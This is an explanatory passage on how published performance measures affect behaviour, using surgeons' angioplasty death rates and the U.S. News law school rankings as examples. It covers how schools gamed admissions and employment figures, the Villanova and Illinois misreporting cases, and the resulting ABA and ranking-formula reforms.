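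Britain began publishing angioplasty results for individual doctors in 2012. Kelham and colleagues describe their group's study of more than 120,000 consecutive patients in London between 2005 and 2015. Later patients were older and sicker, and more of them were in shock or had survived a cardiac arrest. The researchers compared the trend in deaths within 30 days before and after publication began. These deaths had been rising, and publication was associated with a 35% fall. They saw no sign that doctors were avoiding high-risk patients.

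The growing share of shock patients is good evidence that doctors did not widely start avoiding risky cases. But the study included only people who had an angioplasty, so it couldn't show how many others doctors had turned down. If ambulances were bringing more emergencies to London's heart centres, the number treated and the number refused could both have risen. The 35% fall is even weaker evidence, because the study had no comparison group and so couldn't separate the effect of publication from anything else that improved care around 2012.

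Kelham and colleagues suggest that British doctors may care less about their scores because they work in a public health service, where they compete less for patients. That is plausible for planned procedures but, as they acknowledge, less so for emergencies, since a patient in the middle of a heart attack can't compare doctors in either country.

### What do the report cards include now?

New York publishes results for bypass surgery, valve surgery and angioplasty, and still scores both hospitals and doctors, according to the University at Albany. The figures still come out slowly. In April 2023, West Side Spirit's *Lenox Hill’s Cardiac Program Ranked among New York State’s Best* announced newly released ratings for angioplasties done in 2019. The hospital it praised had earned its top mark for non-emergency angioplasty, which the state rates separately.

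Pennsylvania's latest report, which covers procedures from 2023 and 2024, rates hospitals on deaths, readmissions and length of stay after surgery, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Pennsylvania Report Explores Cardiac Procedures, Inpatient and Outpatient Volume Data*. The previous edition, PHC4's *Cardiac Procedures Report 2022-2023*, rated angioplasty for heart attack patients separately from angioplasty for everyone else. Separate ratings keep emergencies in the report without letting them dominate the results for planned procedures, but a hospital can still improve its heart attack score by refusing the sickest patients.

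By 2018, Massachusetts had adopted a narrow exclusion for patients who were still receiving cardiopulmonary resuscitation when the angioplasty began, according to *Public reporting of percutaneous coronary interventions*. This criterion leaves less room for interpretation than "refractory" shock, because a team is either doing chest compressions at that moment or not. Singh and colleagues say the state offers extra risk adjustments for other very sick patients.

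England still reports on its heart surgeons by name. Leivaditis and colleagues, writing in August 2026, describe the United Kingdom as one of the few countries that publish individual surgeons' death rates. The country's national heart audits also report on care. For example, Arden & GEM CSU's *Latest NICOR reports show areas of excellence in cardiovascular services* mentions how many heart failure patients in hospital see a specialist team. A hospital can do well on that indicator no matter how sick its patients are.

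## How did the ranking change whom law schools admit and what they spend money on?

New York's statisticians adjust a surgeon's death rate for how sick her patients were, but U.S. News gave law schools credit for enrolling students who were already strong when they arrived. A law school could therefore raise its score by admitting different people. This was easier for a law school than for a surgeon, because turning applicants away is a normal part of admissions.

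### The formula in the 2000s

Sauder and Espeland (2007), in *Fear of Falling*, list the weights that U.S. News was using in 2005:

| Category | Indicator | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation (40%) | Survey of law school deans and professors | 25% |
| | Survey of practising lawyers and judges | 15% |
| Selectivity (25%) | New students' LSAT scores | 12.5% |
| | New students' undergraduate grades | 10% |
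| | Share of applicants accepted | 2.5% |
| Jobs (20%) | Graduates employed after nine months | 12% |
| | Graduates employed at graduation | 6% |
| | Share passing the bar exam | 2% |
| Resources (15%) | Spending per student on teaching, library and support | 9.75% |
| | Students per teacher | 3% |
| | Other spending per student, mainly financial aid | 1.5% |
| | Books in the library | 0.75% |

The LSAT, the standard admission test for American law schools, is scored from 120 to 180. The bar exam is the licensing test for lawyers. Sauder and Espeland print the bar exam's weight in the ranking as 3%, but the weights add up to 100% only if it was 2%. U.S. News put the indicators on a common scale before weighting them, and rescaled the totals so that the top school got 100.

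Most of the formula was based on a school's reputation, its money, and what its students had achieved before they arrived. Bar exam results, the closest it came to measuring what students learned at the school, counted less than a sixth as much as LSAT scores.

A 1998 study by Klein and Hamilton for the Association of American Law Schools found that schools' median LSAT scores alone could explain 90% of the differences in their ranks. The LSAT would predict rank fairly well even if U.S. News had given it no weight, because schools with high LSAT scores also tend to have famous professors and graduates who find good jobs. That weakens the study as evidence that the LSAT mattered far more than its 12.5% weight implies, which is how critics often cite it. But a school's median LSAT score was one of the few large items in the formula that a dean could change within a year or two, whereas its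 reputation could take decades.

### Why did tiny differences matter so much?

Sauder and Lancaster (2006), in *Do Rankings Matter?*, estimated every law school's score for 2000 to 2003 and found a bell curve, with most schools bunched in the middle. At the time, U.S. News ranked the top 50 schools individually and sorted the other 130 or so into three lower tiers. The cutoffs between the upper tiers fell where schools' scores were closest together.

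Suppose four schools in the middle of the ranking score 50.3, 50.2, 50.1 and 50.0. If the last one gained 0.4 points, it would pass the other three. The same gain would not change the rank of a school near the top if the next school were two points ahead. In a typical year, about 68% of the ranked schools changed places, and Sauder and Lancaster think most of this movement was random.

Business schools were ranked too, but by several magazines and newspapers. In Sauder and Espeland's interviews with 30 business school administrators, deans said that conflicting rankings made small changes matter less and gave them more control over their school's reputation. A dean whose school slips in one ranking can advertise another. Business schools still reported moving money around and gaming the numbers. The comparison also covers mostly elite schools, which may have less to fear from a bad year.

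Law schools could not escape the U.S. News ranking, because no other law school ranking had nearly as much influence. The magazine also ranked every accredited law school, while in other professional fields it ranked only the top 25 or 50. When some law schools refused to send in their figures, U.S. News used its own estimates, which were almost always conservative, so those schools ranked lower than if they had cooperated.

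### What happened when a school's rank changed?

Sauder and Lancaster tested whether applicants paid attention, using data from 1996 to 2003. They compared each school with itself in other years, which rules out explanations based on things that stay the same, such as being in a popular city. They also allowed for the size of the school and for national rises and falls in applications. These are their estimates for schools in the top 50:

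| | One place higher | Ten places higher |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | +19 | +190 |
| Share of applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or more | +0.13 points | +1.3 points |
| Share of applicants the school accepts | −0.2 points | −2 points |
| Share of accepted applicants who enrol | +0.18 points | +1.8 points |

Applicants with scores below 160 didn't seem to care about small differences in rank within the top 50. Further down, schools in the second, third and fourth tiers got about the same number of applications once the researchers had accounted for other differences.

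This method can't rule out other causes. If several well-known professors leave a school, their departure may lower both its rank and its number of applicants. But because so much of the movement in rank is noise, real changes at the schools probably don't explain most of the pattern.

The University of Wisconsin fell from 23rd to 43rd in 1997, and its applications then dropped from 1,915 to 1,536. The loss of 379 is almost exactly what the estimate of 19 per place predicts. The match is partly luck, because applications to top-tier schools fell by an average of 9% anyway, which would have meant about 170 fewer for Wisconsin. Its applicants with LSAT scores above 160 fell from 614 to 444.

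Many administrators feared that such a fall would lead to a weaker class, which would lower the school's rank again. Sauder and Lancaster found evidence of this cycle. For each percentage point a school lost in its share of high-scoring applicants, it later dropped about half a place.

Their own figures suggest, however, that the loop is weak. A ten-place fall lowers the share of high-scoring applicants by 1.3 percentage points, which later lowers the school's rank by about two-thirds of a place. In the next round the school would drop only a small fraction of a place, so the losses shrink rather than build into a death spiral.

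The feedback loop could be stronger through reputation, which made up 40% of the score, but the evidence conflicts. Schmalbeck (2001), cited by Sauder and Lancaster, found that a fall in rank didn't hurt a school's reputation score the following year. *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores* (Henderson and Morriss, 2006) reports that Stake (2006) found that reputation scores did follow earlier changes in rank. If Stake is right, the professors who filled in the survey based their ratings partly on the magazine's earlier rankings.

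The best schools did pull away from the rest over the longer run. Henderson and Morriss compared schools' median LSAT scores in the 1993 and 2004 rankings, grouping the schools by where they had started in 1992:

| Position in 1992 | Average median LSAT, 1993 | Change by 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 16 | 166.5 | +1.7 |
| Rest of the top quarter | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Second quarter | 158.1 | +0.5 |
| Third quarter | 156.6 | −1.6 |
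| Bottom quarter | 153.1 | −1.3 |

A self-fulfilling ranking would produce this pattern, but so could other things. Outside the top quarter, schools did better if they were cheap or close to many large corporate law firms. Across all schools, the median fell by about a third of a point, so the competition for high scorers mostly moved them from one school to another. Henderson and Morriss call this competition a "positional arms race", in which schools spend more and more on a contest they can't all win.

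### Where did the money go?

Sauder and Espeland's main evidence on spending comes from 140 long interviews with deans, other administrators, professors and staff from 70 of the roughly 200 accredited law schools. About half took place at seven schools, which they picked to cover all four tiers and a range of histories in the ranking. For the rest, they looked for people at different kinds of school and asked each one to suggest others, stopping when they learned little from new interviews.

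Interviews are a good way to find out what schools do, but not how many do it. Most of the people Sauder and Espeland interviewed also had a grievance against the rankings. In 2005, 173 of 181 deans signed a public letter condemning them. The Law School Admission Council, which wrote the letter and sent it to everyone who registered for the LSAT, funded the interviews and the statistical study of applications. Sauder and Espeland sought out deans who liked the rankings, but supporters still made up less than 5% of the people they interviewed.

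Deans complained most about brochures. A quarter of a school's score came from a survey of deans and professors, so schools mailed them glossy accounts of their own achievements, especially in the weeks before the survey went out each October. One marketing director called this "sweeps week", after the periods when American television stations compete for ratings. Many deans said they threw other schools' brochures away unread. One new dean found that the school was spending more than $100,000 a year to produce and mail a magazine, plus the salary of a full-time employee. The magazine also went to former students and judges, so not all of this spending was for the ranking.

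Law schools kept sending out brochures because they were afraid to stop. One dean blamed his school's fall to the fourth tier on not having sent any. He may have been wrong, but a dean who stops sending them and then sees the school fall will have a hard time explaining it to the trustees.

Scholarships probably mattered more to students. Many admissions staff said they had moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores, and four admissions deans at a recruitment fair agreed that merit scholarships had almost entirely replaced need-based ones. Students with high scores learned to bargain by telling one school that a higher-ranked one had already offered them money.

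A scholarship of this kind is a discount, and other students pay full price. Henderson and Morriss point out that students with lower scores, many of whom borrow to cover their fees, can end up subsidising the high scorers. The interviews don't show how large this subsidy was. Undergraduate colleges had also begun to negotiate prices with individual students, so law schools might have done the same without a ranking.

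The ranking also changed jobs within the schools. Graduates' employment made up 18% of the score, and deans reported that careers offices had shifted from advising students to maximizing the employment figures. Staff spent a lot of time tracking down former students, because a graduate's job can help the score only if the school knows about it. Some schools also exaggerated the figures. One dean worried about hiring a teacher to lower the student-to-staff ratio from 14.6 to perhaps 13.6 when the school might need something else more.

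Some of the new spending may have been good for students. U.S. News also ranked the best schools in certain specialties, and the dean of a third-tier school said it had invested heavily in intellectual property law as a result. The programme attracted students who had turned down higher-ranked schools.

### Why is 161 as good as 175?

U.S. News usually judged a class by its median LSAT score, the score of the student in the middle. In a made-up class of 101 students, 44 score above 160, 12 score exactly 160 and 45 score below it, so the median, the 51st score, is 160. To raise the median to 161, the school needs 51 students with at least 161, so it has to replace seven of its lower scorers. Seven new students with 161 would achieve this as well as seven with 175, and a student with 145 lowers the median no more than one with 159.

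The school therefore gets more for its money from applicants who score just above its target than from those who score far above it. Henderson and Morriss describe a supposedly widespread tactic at schools aiming for a median score of, for example, 159. A school with $15,000 to spend could offer it all to one applicant with a 170, but it would do much better to offer $3,000 each to five applicants with 160s.

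U.S. News scored undergraduate grades separately from the LSAT, and this helps applicants who are strong on one and weak on the other. Take a school with medians of 160 and 3.6 (on the usual four-point scale for American grades) that has two places left and must choose between two pairs of invented applicants:

| | LSAT scores | Grades | Average for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong number each | 161 and 147 | 2.8 and 3.9 | 154 and 3.35 |
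| Slightly below both medians | 159 and 159 | 3.55 and 3.55 | 159 and 3.55 |

The first pair adds one student above and one below each median, so neither median moves. The second pair adds two students below both medians, which can lower the medians but not raise them. A school that cares about its rank will choose the first pair, even though the second has better numbers on average and neither applicant in it has a serious weakness.

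### Moving students out of the count

A school could also raise its median while still teaching the same students and charging them fees. U.S. News counted only full-time first-year students. If the imaginary school moves 14 of its 45 students who scored below 160 into a part-time programme, 87 of its 101 students remain full-time. The middle one is now the 44th from the top, so the median rises to 161.

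A professor who had chaired admissions at a top-50 school told Sauder and Espeland that the school had moved 30 students into its part-time programme, and knew of other schools doing the same. Another administrator described rival schools that admitted weak applicants on "probation". These students took one course fewer in the first year, made it up in the summer, and were ordinary students by the second year.

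This isn't necessarily bad for the students, some of whom might otherwise have been rejected. But it makes the published median misleading, much as leaving out shock patients can make a hospital's death rate misleading.

Elite schools rarely had part-time programmes. They could instead shrink the first-year class, admit only the applicants with the best scores, and replace the lost fees a year later by taking transfer students, whose LSAT scores never counted in the ranking.

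Henderson and Morriss tested whether the two tactics were linked to changes in median LSAT scores between 1993 and 2004. For schools outside the top quarter, they checked whether the share of full-time students had fallen. For schools in the top quarter, only three of which had part-time programmes, they checked whether the first-year class had shrunk. They concluded that both tactics "appear to work". But they had no data on motives, and a school that cuts its class for other reasons will also tend to see its median rise. They also couldn't tell whether transfer students had filled the empty places at the top schools.

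Later figures show that some top schools did take large numbers of transfers. When the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, first made schools report where their transfer students came from, Georgetown had accepted 113, according to Tipping the Scales' *Poaching Law Students*. American University had lost 55 first-year students to George Washington University, a higher-ranked school in the same city. Inside Higher Ed reports that an associate dean at American called George Washington "downright predatory", while George Washington said it didn't actively solicit transfers.

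AccessLex (2022) found that schools with lower LSAT medians and lower U.S. News ranks tend to lose more students to transfers. When a student who transferred after her first year passes the bar exam, her new school gets all the credit, even though her original school taught her many of the subjects on the exam.

The students who transfer presumably think they are better off. Top schools' use of first-year results to choose them also has some merit, since those results show how well the students do in law school and, AccessLex notes, strongly predict whether they will pass the bar exam. Oddly, U.S. News ignored these students' test scores while rewarding schools for a one-point difference in everyone else's.

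### Did minority applicants lose places?

Many administrators told Sauder and Espeland that the ranking made it harder to admit a diverse class. Minority students, older students and those from poor families tend to have lower LSAT scores, so admitting more of them could lower a school's median. A professor at a first-tier school used to ask students in a tax class about their family income for a teaching exercise, but stopped when only one reported less than $40,000.

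Some interviewees thought this worry was mistaken. They argued that as long as U.S. News uses the median, a school can get the median it wants and still fill the lower half of the class with anyone it likes.

The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Fifty of the 101 students in the imaginary class can have any test score without lowering the median. But a disadvantaged applicant with modest grades has to compete for those places with applicants who also have poor test scores but whose excellent grades help the school's median grades. A change in the ranking's rules can also reduce the number of these places. Henderson and Morriss note that in 2005 U.S. News replaced the median with the midpoint between the 25th and 75th percentile scores. Under that rule, only about a quarter of the class can have any score, because the 25th percentile counts too.

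There is fairly good evidence that schools felt pressure to admit fewer minority students, but it is not known how many students lost a place as a result. Between 2010 and 2013, black and Hispanic students became more likely to attend schools with lower median LSAT scores, while white and Asian students became more likely to attend schools with higher ones. The competition for high scores may have contributed to this, but applications to law schools also fell steeply in those years, which changed everyone's chances of admission.

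### The case for the ranking

Before 1990, applicants comparing law schools had to rely on acquaintances, college advisers and a few guidebooks. In its March 1990 rankings issue, U.S. News complained that it was easier to compare compact-disc players than professional schools, and that some educators liked it that way. The legal scholar Mitchell Berger (2001) argued that the ranking gave applicants useful information in a convenient form and made law schools accountable for the education they provided.

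A few deans agreed. One told Sauder and Espeland that a dean used to be able to "pontificate about how great his program was", and that the numbers had made this harder. Even some critics admitted that schools should have been asking all along how many of their graduates found jobs or passed the bar exam. New deans also found the ranking useful for pushing changes past a reluctant faculty.

This defence is strongest for jobs and the bar exam, because a school that improves its results on those has usually helped its students. But they made up only a fifth of the score. A higher LSAT median shows that a school has attracted different students, but not whether it teaches them better. Neither the interviews nor the study of applications measured whether graduates became better lawyers, so the evidence for the benefits, and for many of the harms, is what deans on each side said.

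Russell Korobkin (1998) defended the ranking by arguing that it doesn't have to be accurate. If the best students and the best employers all follow the same list, they will find each other at the top schools, which saves everyone time. He may well be right, but a list that never changed would work just as well, and schools would have no reason to spend $100,000 on brochures to raise their rank.

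## How did law schools bend the statistics they reported, and what did audits change?

A law school can improve its reported statistics by changing how it counts, which costs very little compared with recruiting high scorers through scholarships. U.S. News took most of the schools' figures on trust. *Law Deans in Jail* (Cloud and Shepherd, 2013) quotes a 2011 letter in which the magazine's editor, Brian Kelly, told deans that it relied on "a certain amount of goodwill and ethical behavior". He wrote that enforcing standards was mainly the job of the schools' accreditor, the American Bar Association (ABA).

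### Any job counted

For years, the employment rates that law schools published included part-time, temporary and non-legal jobs, according to Yellen (2012), who chaired the ABA subcommittee that rewrote the rules on job data. A graduate who served coffee two days a week counted as much as one who had joined a law firm. Hardly anyone minded while most graduates found good jobs. Legal hiring collapsed after the financial crisis of 2008, but most schools still reported that around 90% of their graduates were employed.

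These figures could be perfectly accurate. Yellen prints a detailed breakdown for his own school, Loyola University Chicago, which had 251 graduates in 2011. The employment rate depends on which jobs one counts:

| Jobs counted | Graduates | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Any job | 218 | 87% |
| Full-time, long-term jobs | 168 | 67% |
| Full-time, long-term jobs that require passing the bar exam | 126 | 50% |

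An applicant who saw only the first figure might reasonably have thought that nearly nine in ten graduates were working as lawyers. The 50% figure is much closer to what most applicants wanted to know, though it isn't a measure of success either, because some of the other graduates may have preferred different careers.

### Graduates who didn't reply

A school also has to decide how to count graduates it can't reach. Loyola reported that 91.6% of its 2009 graduates had jobs, but it counted only the 299 whose status it knew. Counting the other eight as jobless would have lowered the rate to 89%.

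The choice of rule matters more when a school has lost touch with many graduates. In an invented example, 150 of a school's 200 graduates say they are employed, 20 say they are not, and 30 don't reply. The school's employment rate is 88% if it leaves out the 30 and 75% if it counts them as jobless.

Leaving graduates whose status is unknown out of the employment rate gives careers staff a reason not to look too hard for those who are probably unemployed. If the school had never heard from ten of its 20 jobless graduates, its rate would have been 94%. Counting all graduates of unknown status as jobless removes that incentive, but it also lowers the rate of a school with poor records, even if the missing graduates have jobs.

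Poor records lowered the University of Texas's rank. In the 1997 ranking, it reported that 90% of its graduates had jobs after nine months, and it placed 18th. The next year, with replies missing from 61 graduates, it reported 84% and fell to 29th. U.S. News refused to reconsider. In 1999, Texas reported 96% and rose to 15th.

Other indicators may also have changed in those years, so the missing replies may not explain all eleven places. But it is hard to believe the school got so much worse in one year and then better than ever in the next. Cloud and Shepherd attribute the low figure to an apparent reporting mistake. Cases like this help explain why careers staff spent so much time tracking down former students.

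Missing replies also distorted salary figures. Yellen says that schools often know the salaries of half their graduates or fewer, and that higher earners are more likely to reply. According to *The Evaporating Trust in American Legal Education*, schools published salary figures without disclosing how few graduates had supplied them. An applicant can learn little from a median salary of $100,000 if only the best-paid third of the class reported their pay.

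### Jobs that the school paid for

A school could also raise its employment rate by hiring its own jobless graduates. The rate was based on whether graduates had jobs on a single date, February 15, about nine months after most of them had finished, so a temporary job that covered that date raised the rate as much as a permanent one.

This could be very cheap. Suppose a school with 250 graduates has 200 in work, or 80%. It hires 15 of the rest part-time for a few weeks around February 15 and pays them $2,000 each. For $30,000, its employment rate rises to 86%. That is as large as the change that accompanied Texas's fall of eleven places, and it costs less than a third of what one dean's school was spending on its promotional magazine. (The numbers for the imaginary school are invented.)

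Some schools began hiring large numbers of their own graduates for temporary jobs. Yellen reports that the schools called these jobs a bridge into practice during a bad economy, while sceptics thought they existed to prop up employment rates. Both could be true of the same job. A few months of paid legal work may help a graduate find something better, but the school would have had a reason to offer the job in February even if it didn't help. Jobs that ended soon after the survey date would suggest that the school wanted to raise its employment rate, but a single rate couldn't show when the jobs ended.

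### Two answers to the same question

The rules allowed schools to count a café job as employment. But if a school gave two organisations different LSAT medians for the same class, at least one of those medians was wrong.

In 1995, U.S. News compared the medians schools had sent it with those they had sent the ABA. It listed 29 schools, out of 177, that had given the magazine a higher number than they gave the ABA. A year later, it listed 13. Some of the 29 may have made honest mistakes, but the drop suggests many schools could report the right number once they knew someone would compare the two and print their names.

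However, the comparison could not catch a school that sent the same false median to both organisations. The schools in the two best-known cases of misreporting, which came to light in 2011, had done this.

### Villanova

In January 2011, John Gotanda had been dean of Villanova University's law school, in Pennsylvania, for a few weeks. A task force studying whether students' LSAT scores predicted their bar exam results told him that the scores the school had sent to the ABA looked wrong. The university hired an outside law firm the next day, and the school publicly disclosed the problem within two weeks. Above the Law's *Villanova Might Need A Kiss From Mommy* reprints Gotanda's later memo on the findings.

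For the classes that entered from 2005 to 2009, the school had reported median LSAT scores two or three points too high and median undergraduate grades up to 0.16 too high on the four-point scale. It had also misreported how many applicants it admitted from 2007 to 2009. The figures for 2010 were correct.

Two or three points is a lot, given how many students a school may have to replace to raise its median honestly by one.

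Villanova's former dean had directed the misreporting and three other officials had secretly carried it out, according to the ABA's censure letter, as described in ABA Journal's *ABA Raps Villanova re Inaccurate Admission Data*. The letter said the offence would have justified probation or even loss of accreditation. But Villanova had reported itself, corrected the figures and parted with everyone responsible, so the ABA instead censured the school publicly. It made Villanova post the censure online for two years and required audits of its data for at least two years, but imposed no fine. The Association of American Law Schools, a membership body, later put Villanova on probation for two years, according to WHYY's *Villanova Law School put on 2-year probation*.

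Villanova's penalty in the rankings was more visible. U.S. News refused to correct the list it was already selling, citing a policy of never revising past rankings. In the next ranking, which used accurate figures, Villanova fell from 67th to 84th (Mercer, Associated Press, 2011). The drop gives a rough idea of how much the false numbers had raised its rank, although other things may also have changed.

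In The National Jurist's *What to make of the Villanova censure*, a person close to the ABA committee that handled the case worried that inflated scores could permanently benefit a school by attracting better applicants, who would raise its true scores until it no longer needed to lie. This could happen, but the effect is probably small, since Sauder and Lancaster found that even in the top 50, a higher rank brought in few extra high scorers.

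### Illinois

On August 26, 2011, somebody tipped off the University of Illinois's ethics office that the law school's figures for its new class were wrong. The university hired a law firm and a data analysis firm, which checked ten years of published figures against the original records from the Law School Admission Council, the organisation that runs the LSAT.

The count of false years kept growing. The university first admitted to one, then four, and finally six, after an inquiry that cost $1 million, as Above the Law's *Illinois Law and the Lone Gunman Theory of Admissions Fraud* (2011) recounts with some relish. The Daily Illini's *College of Law investigation finds four years worth of misreported data* (2011) gives these false medians for the last four classes, which the school names by their year of graduation:

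| Class | Indicator | Reported median | True median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | LSAT | 166 | 165 |
| 2012 | LSAT | 166 | 165 |
| 2013 | Grades | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 2014 | LSAT | 168 | 163 |
| 2014 | Grades | 3.81 | 3.70 |

The school had put the five-point lie about the class of 2014 on its website and in emails, but it hadn't yet sent it to the ABA or U.S. News when the tip came in, so the lie never reached the ranking. The final report added the classes of 2008 and 2010 to those with false data, and also found false acceptance rates for four classes. In three of those four, the school had both overstated the number of applicants and understated the number of offers, according to ABA Journal's *U of Illinois Law School Admits To Six Years of False LSAT/GPA*.

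Applicants may have chosen Illinois because of these false figures. The school itself appears to have used the true data for admissions and scholarship decisions, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Law student profile data inquiry complete*.

The university blamed only Paul Pless, the assistant dean for admissions, who resigned. The investigators found no evidence that anyone else knew. Pless's salary had risen from $72,000 in 2004 to $130,051 in 2011 while the school's numbers appeared to improve, according to The Daily Illini's *College of Law investigation report released, Dean Pless resigned* (2011).

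Some people doubted that Pless acted alone. One student told Above the Law that he had too little reason to, but this objection is weak given his pay rises. The agreement under which the Washington State Bar later reprimanded him is a better reason for doubt. According to ABA Journal's *Fudging admissions data brings ethics troubles for two former law school officials*, it stated only that Pless had contributed to some of the false data and had no procedures to ensure that figures other staff handled were accurate. But both sides had to agree on the wording, so the softer account doesn't prove that others were involved.

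The ABA was harsher on Illinois than on Villanova. "The College of Law cheated," it wrote in its censure. It fined the school $250,000, its first fine for breaking its rule on consumer information, and ordered the school to hire a monitor for two years. ABA Journal's *U of Illinois Law School Is Publicly Censured by the ABA* reports that the school accepted everything except the fine, which it called inconsistent with an earlier case.

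Illinois's argument had some merit, because it too had told the ABA about the problem, and for the classes of 2011 to 2013 its LSAT figures were off by at most one point, while Villanova's were off by two or three. But Illinois had falsified figures for more classes, and a second scandal within a year may have persuaded the ABA that a censure alone wasn't enough.

The ABA also faulted Illinois for setting aggressive recruiting goals, putting one person in charge of admissions decisions, and letting him benefit from meeting the goals with no effective check on his numbers. The school also had a programme that admitted students who had never taken the LSAT and so couldn't lower its median score. The ABA withdrew permission for the programme because the school had designed it mainly to improve its ranking.

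### What changed in the job figures?

The first push for better employment data came from two Vanderbilt University students, who founded a campaign group called Law School Transparency in 2009. The next year, they asked all 199 accredited law schools to publish the detailed job data the schools were already collecting. McEntee and Lynch (2012) report in *A Way Forward* that 187 schools didn't reply, ten declined, and one agreed but then changed its mind.

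The group had more success with U.S. News. After about five months of letters, the magazine agreed to publish more of the employment data it held, without changing its formula, according to *U S News To Reform Its Disclosure Of Surveyed Employment Data* (McEntee and Lynch, 2010).

In 2011, the ABA began collecting a record for each graduate instead of only class totals. In August 2012, it approved a stricter version of Standard 509, its rule on what schools must tell applicants. Each school had to post a standard table of its graduates' jobs every year and keep three years of tables online. The table separates full-time from part-time jobs, long-term from short-term ones, and jobs that require passing the bar exam from those that don't. A school that advertises salaries has to say how many graduates the figures cover.

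Jobs funded by the school or its university got their own line. Loyola had seven in 2011, all part-time and short-term. An applicant could subtract them and see the overall employment rate fall from 87% to 84%. The separate line made these jobs much less likely to impress a careful reader, but a school would still gain by paying for them if U.S. News gave them full credit. It might even have reason to pay for longer, full-time jobs, which look better in the table. That would help some graduates, though it would be an expensive way to do so.

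The ABA rejected one proposal from Yellen's committee, which wanted schools to publish the 25th, 50th and 75th percentile salaries for every job category with at least five known salaries. The ABA's council apparently thought that figures based on so few people would mislead applicants. Small samples are a problem, as New York's surgeons knew, but without these figures an applicant may have no idea what a particular school's graduates earn.

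Schools were slow to comply with the new rule. In February 2013, Law School Transparency told them what was missing from their websites, and 84 updated their job data within three weeks. But 49% of schools still had some problem under Standard 509, according to Above the Law's *When Even Members of the T14 Don't Comply With ABA Standards* (2013). Many schools evidently needed a reminder from a small campaign group to follow their accreditor's rule, though omitting a table is different from publishing a false one.

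### What can an audit catch?

A task force with another purpose found Villanova's false scores, and an informant revealed Illinois's. Neither case came to light through a routine audit, although LSAT scores are among the easiest figures to check because the Law School Admission Council already holds them. Investigators at Illinois found the false medians by comparing the school's published figures with the council's data, and an auditor could have done the same every year.

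Job figures are harder to audit because no outside body holds a matching record. But because the ABA's data list graduates individually instead of giving only a class total, an auditor can pick a name and ask the school for proof of that person's job.

But an audit of employment data can only test whether a school followed the counting rules. Accountants who examined two years of Villanova's employment data found no material errors, and the Illinois inquiry found no misreporting of jobs either. Both schools may have been more honest about jobs, or they may have had no need to lie when any job counted. The new categories probably did more than an audit could to correct the misleading employment rates, because most of those rates were accurate under the old rules.

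It is uncertain how much the penalties deterred other schools. *Improving Law School Transparency* argues that misreporting must have become less common after the ABA punished Villanova and Illinois, which is plausible but not based on a count of cases. The same article warns against punishing individual lawyers who fail to report misconduct promptly, because an employee who had kept quiet for a year would have a personal reason to stay quiet. This warning deserves weight because an informant exposed the misreporting at Illinois.

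Some reported figures were still false. The University of St. Thomas's law school in Minnesota sent U.S. News incorrect information in 2011, and this time the magazine moved the school to its unranked category. Cloud and Shepherd had suggested removing schools from the ranking this way in an early draft of their article. Removing a school protects readers better than leaving a false rank in place. If schools expect to lose their rank whenever an error is discovered, they have more reason to check their figures before reporting them, but less reason to admit a mistake they find later.

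### Graduates go to court

From 2011, graduates sued 15 law schools for consumer fraud over their employment figures. Most of the suits failed. In the case against New York Law School, a state appeals court accepted in December 2012 that the published figures had probably given some applicants an incomplete or even false impression. It still upheld the dismissal because it didn't think the school had deceived them in the legal sense. In 2016, a jury in San Diego found in favour of Thomas Jefferson School of Law.

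Cloud and Shepherd argue that the schools' best defence, that their numbers were literally true, wouldn't protect them from criminal charges. They cite a man who sold building plots in the Arizona desert by advertising that they were five miles from Lake Mead. The lake was five miles away in a straight line but between 15 and 40 miles by road, and the courts held that he was guilty of mail fraud. An employment rate that includes café jobs is misleading in much the same way. Prosecutors also don't have to show that any particular student relied on the figure or lost money because of it.

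This argument is about what prosecutors could do, and nobody had tested it on a law school's job figures. It looks strongest where a school has submitted simply false numbers. In 2021, a federal jury convicted Moshe Porat, a former dean of Temple University's business school, of fraud over false data the school had given U.S. News for its business school rankings. A judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

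## Did new formulas or withdrawal from the ranking stop the gaming?

U.S. News couldn't fine or sue law schools, but it often changed its formula. In a 2016 Good Authority interview, *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News*, Espeland and Sauder said the magazine made some of these changes to discourage particular kinds of gaming. Schools then found new tactics. They also copied one another's, which removed much of the advantage. After some schools began counting any job as employment, rivals whose rank had slipped did the same, even if they thought it made the figures less useful.

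### Counting part-time students

In 2009, U.S. News began including part-time students' test scores and grades in the main ranking. In the imaginary class of 101, the school had raised its median LSAT score from 160 to 161 by moving 14 low scorers into a part-time programme. Under the new rule, moving them would leave the median at 160.

The school could still get its 161 by rejecting those 14 applicants and filling their places a year later with transfer students, whose scores didn't count. It would lose only one year of fees from those places. The 14 applicants would be worse off than under the old trick, which gave them a place. The new rule also gave schools a reason to shrink part-time programmes whose students had lower scores, although U.S. News publishes a separate part-time ranking that partly offsets that incentive.

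The large transfer intakes at Georgetown and George Washington became known a few years after the change, which is consistent with schools having switched tactics. But transfer students also pay fees, so a school might want them anyway. In Inside INdiana Business' *US News announces changes, but law schools still skeptical of rankings*, Stake, the professor who had found that reputation scores follow earlier changes in rank, complained that even the 2023 overhaul would not address transfers.

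### Discounting some jobs

The ABA's detailed job tables let U.S. News close another loophole by giving only partial credit for jobs that were part-time, short-term or paid for by the school. The imaginary school described earlier, which spent $30,000 to hire 15 jobless graduates for a few weeks in February, would now improve its score much less by doing so. According to The College Fix, a spokesperson said the magazine wanted to know whether schools were helping students find positions "in the open job market".

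U.S. News had used school funding to identify jobs that existed only for the ranking, but schools also pay for real jobs. Some pay graduates to spend a year or more in public-service law, where salaries are low, and the discount reduced the credit for these fellowships too.

In 2023 it partly reversed the rule. TaxProf Blog (2026), a blog about legal education, reprints the current version, which gives a school-funded fellowship full credit if it is full-time, lasts at least a year, and either requires passing the bar exam or uses a law degree. These conditions are a better test than who pays. If each fellowship cost $50,000 (an invented figure), hiring the same 15 graduates would cost the school $750,000, or 25 times as much as the February jobs, and the graduates would get a year of legal work. But a rich school can afford that far more easily than a poor one.

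It is unclear how many school-funded jobs disappeared under the discount, or how many have come back since. The current rule also gives full credit for graduates who go on to further study, so a school could in principle offer its unemployed graduates cheap places in its own master's programs.

### Yale and Harvard withdraw

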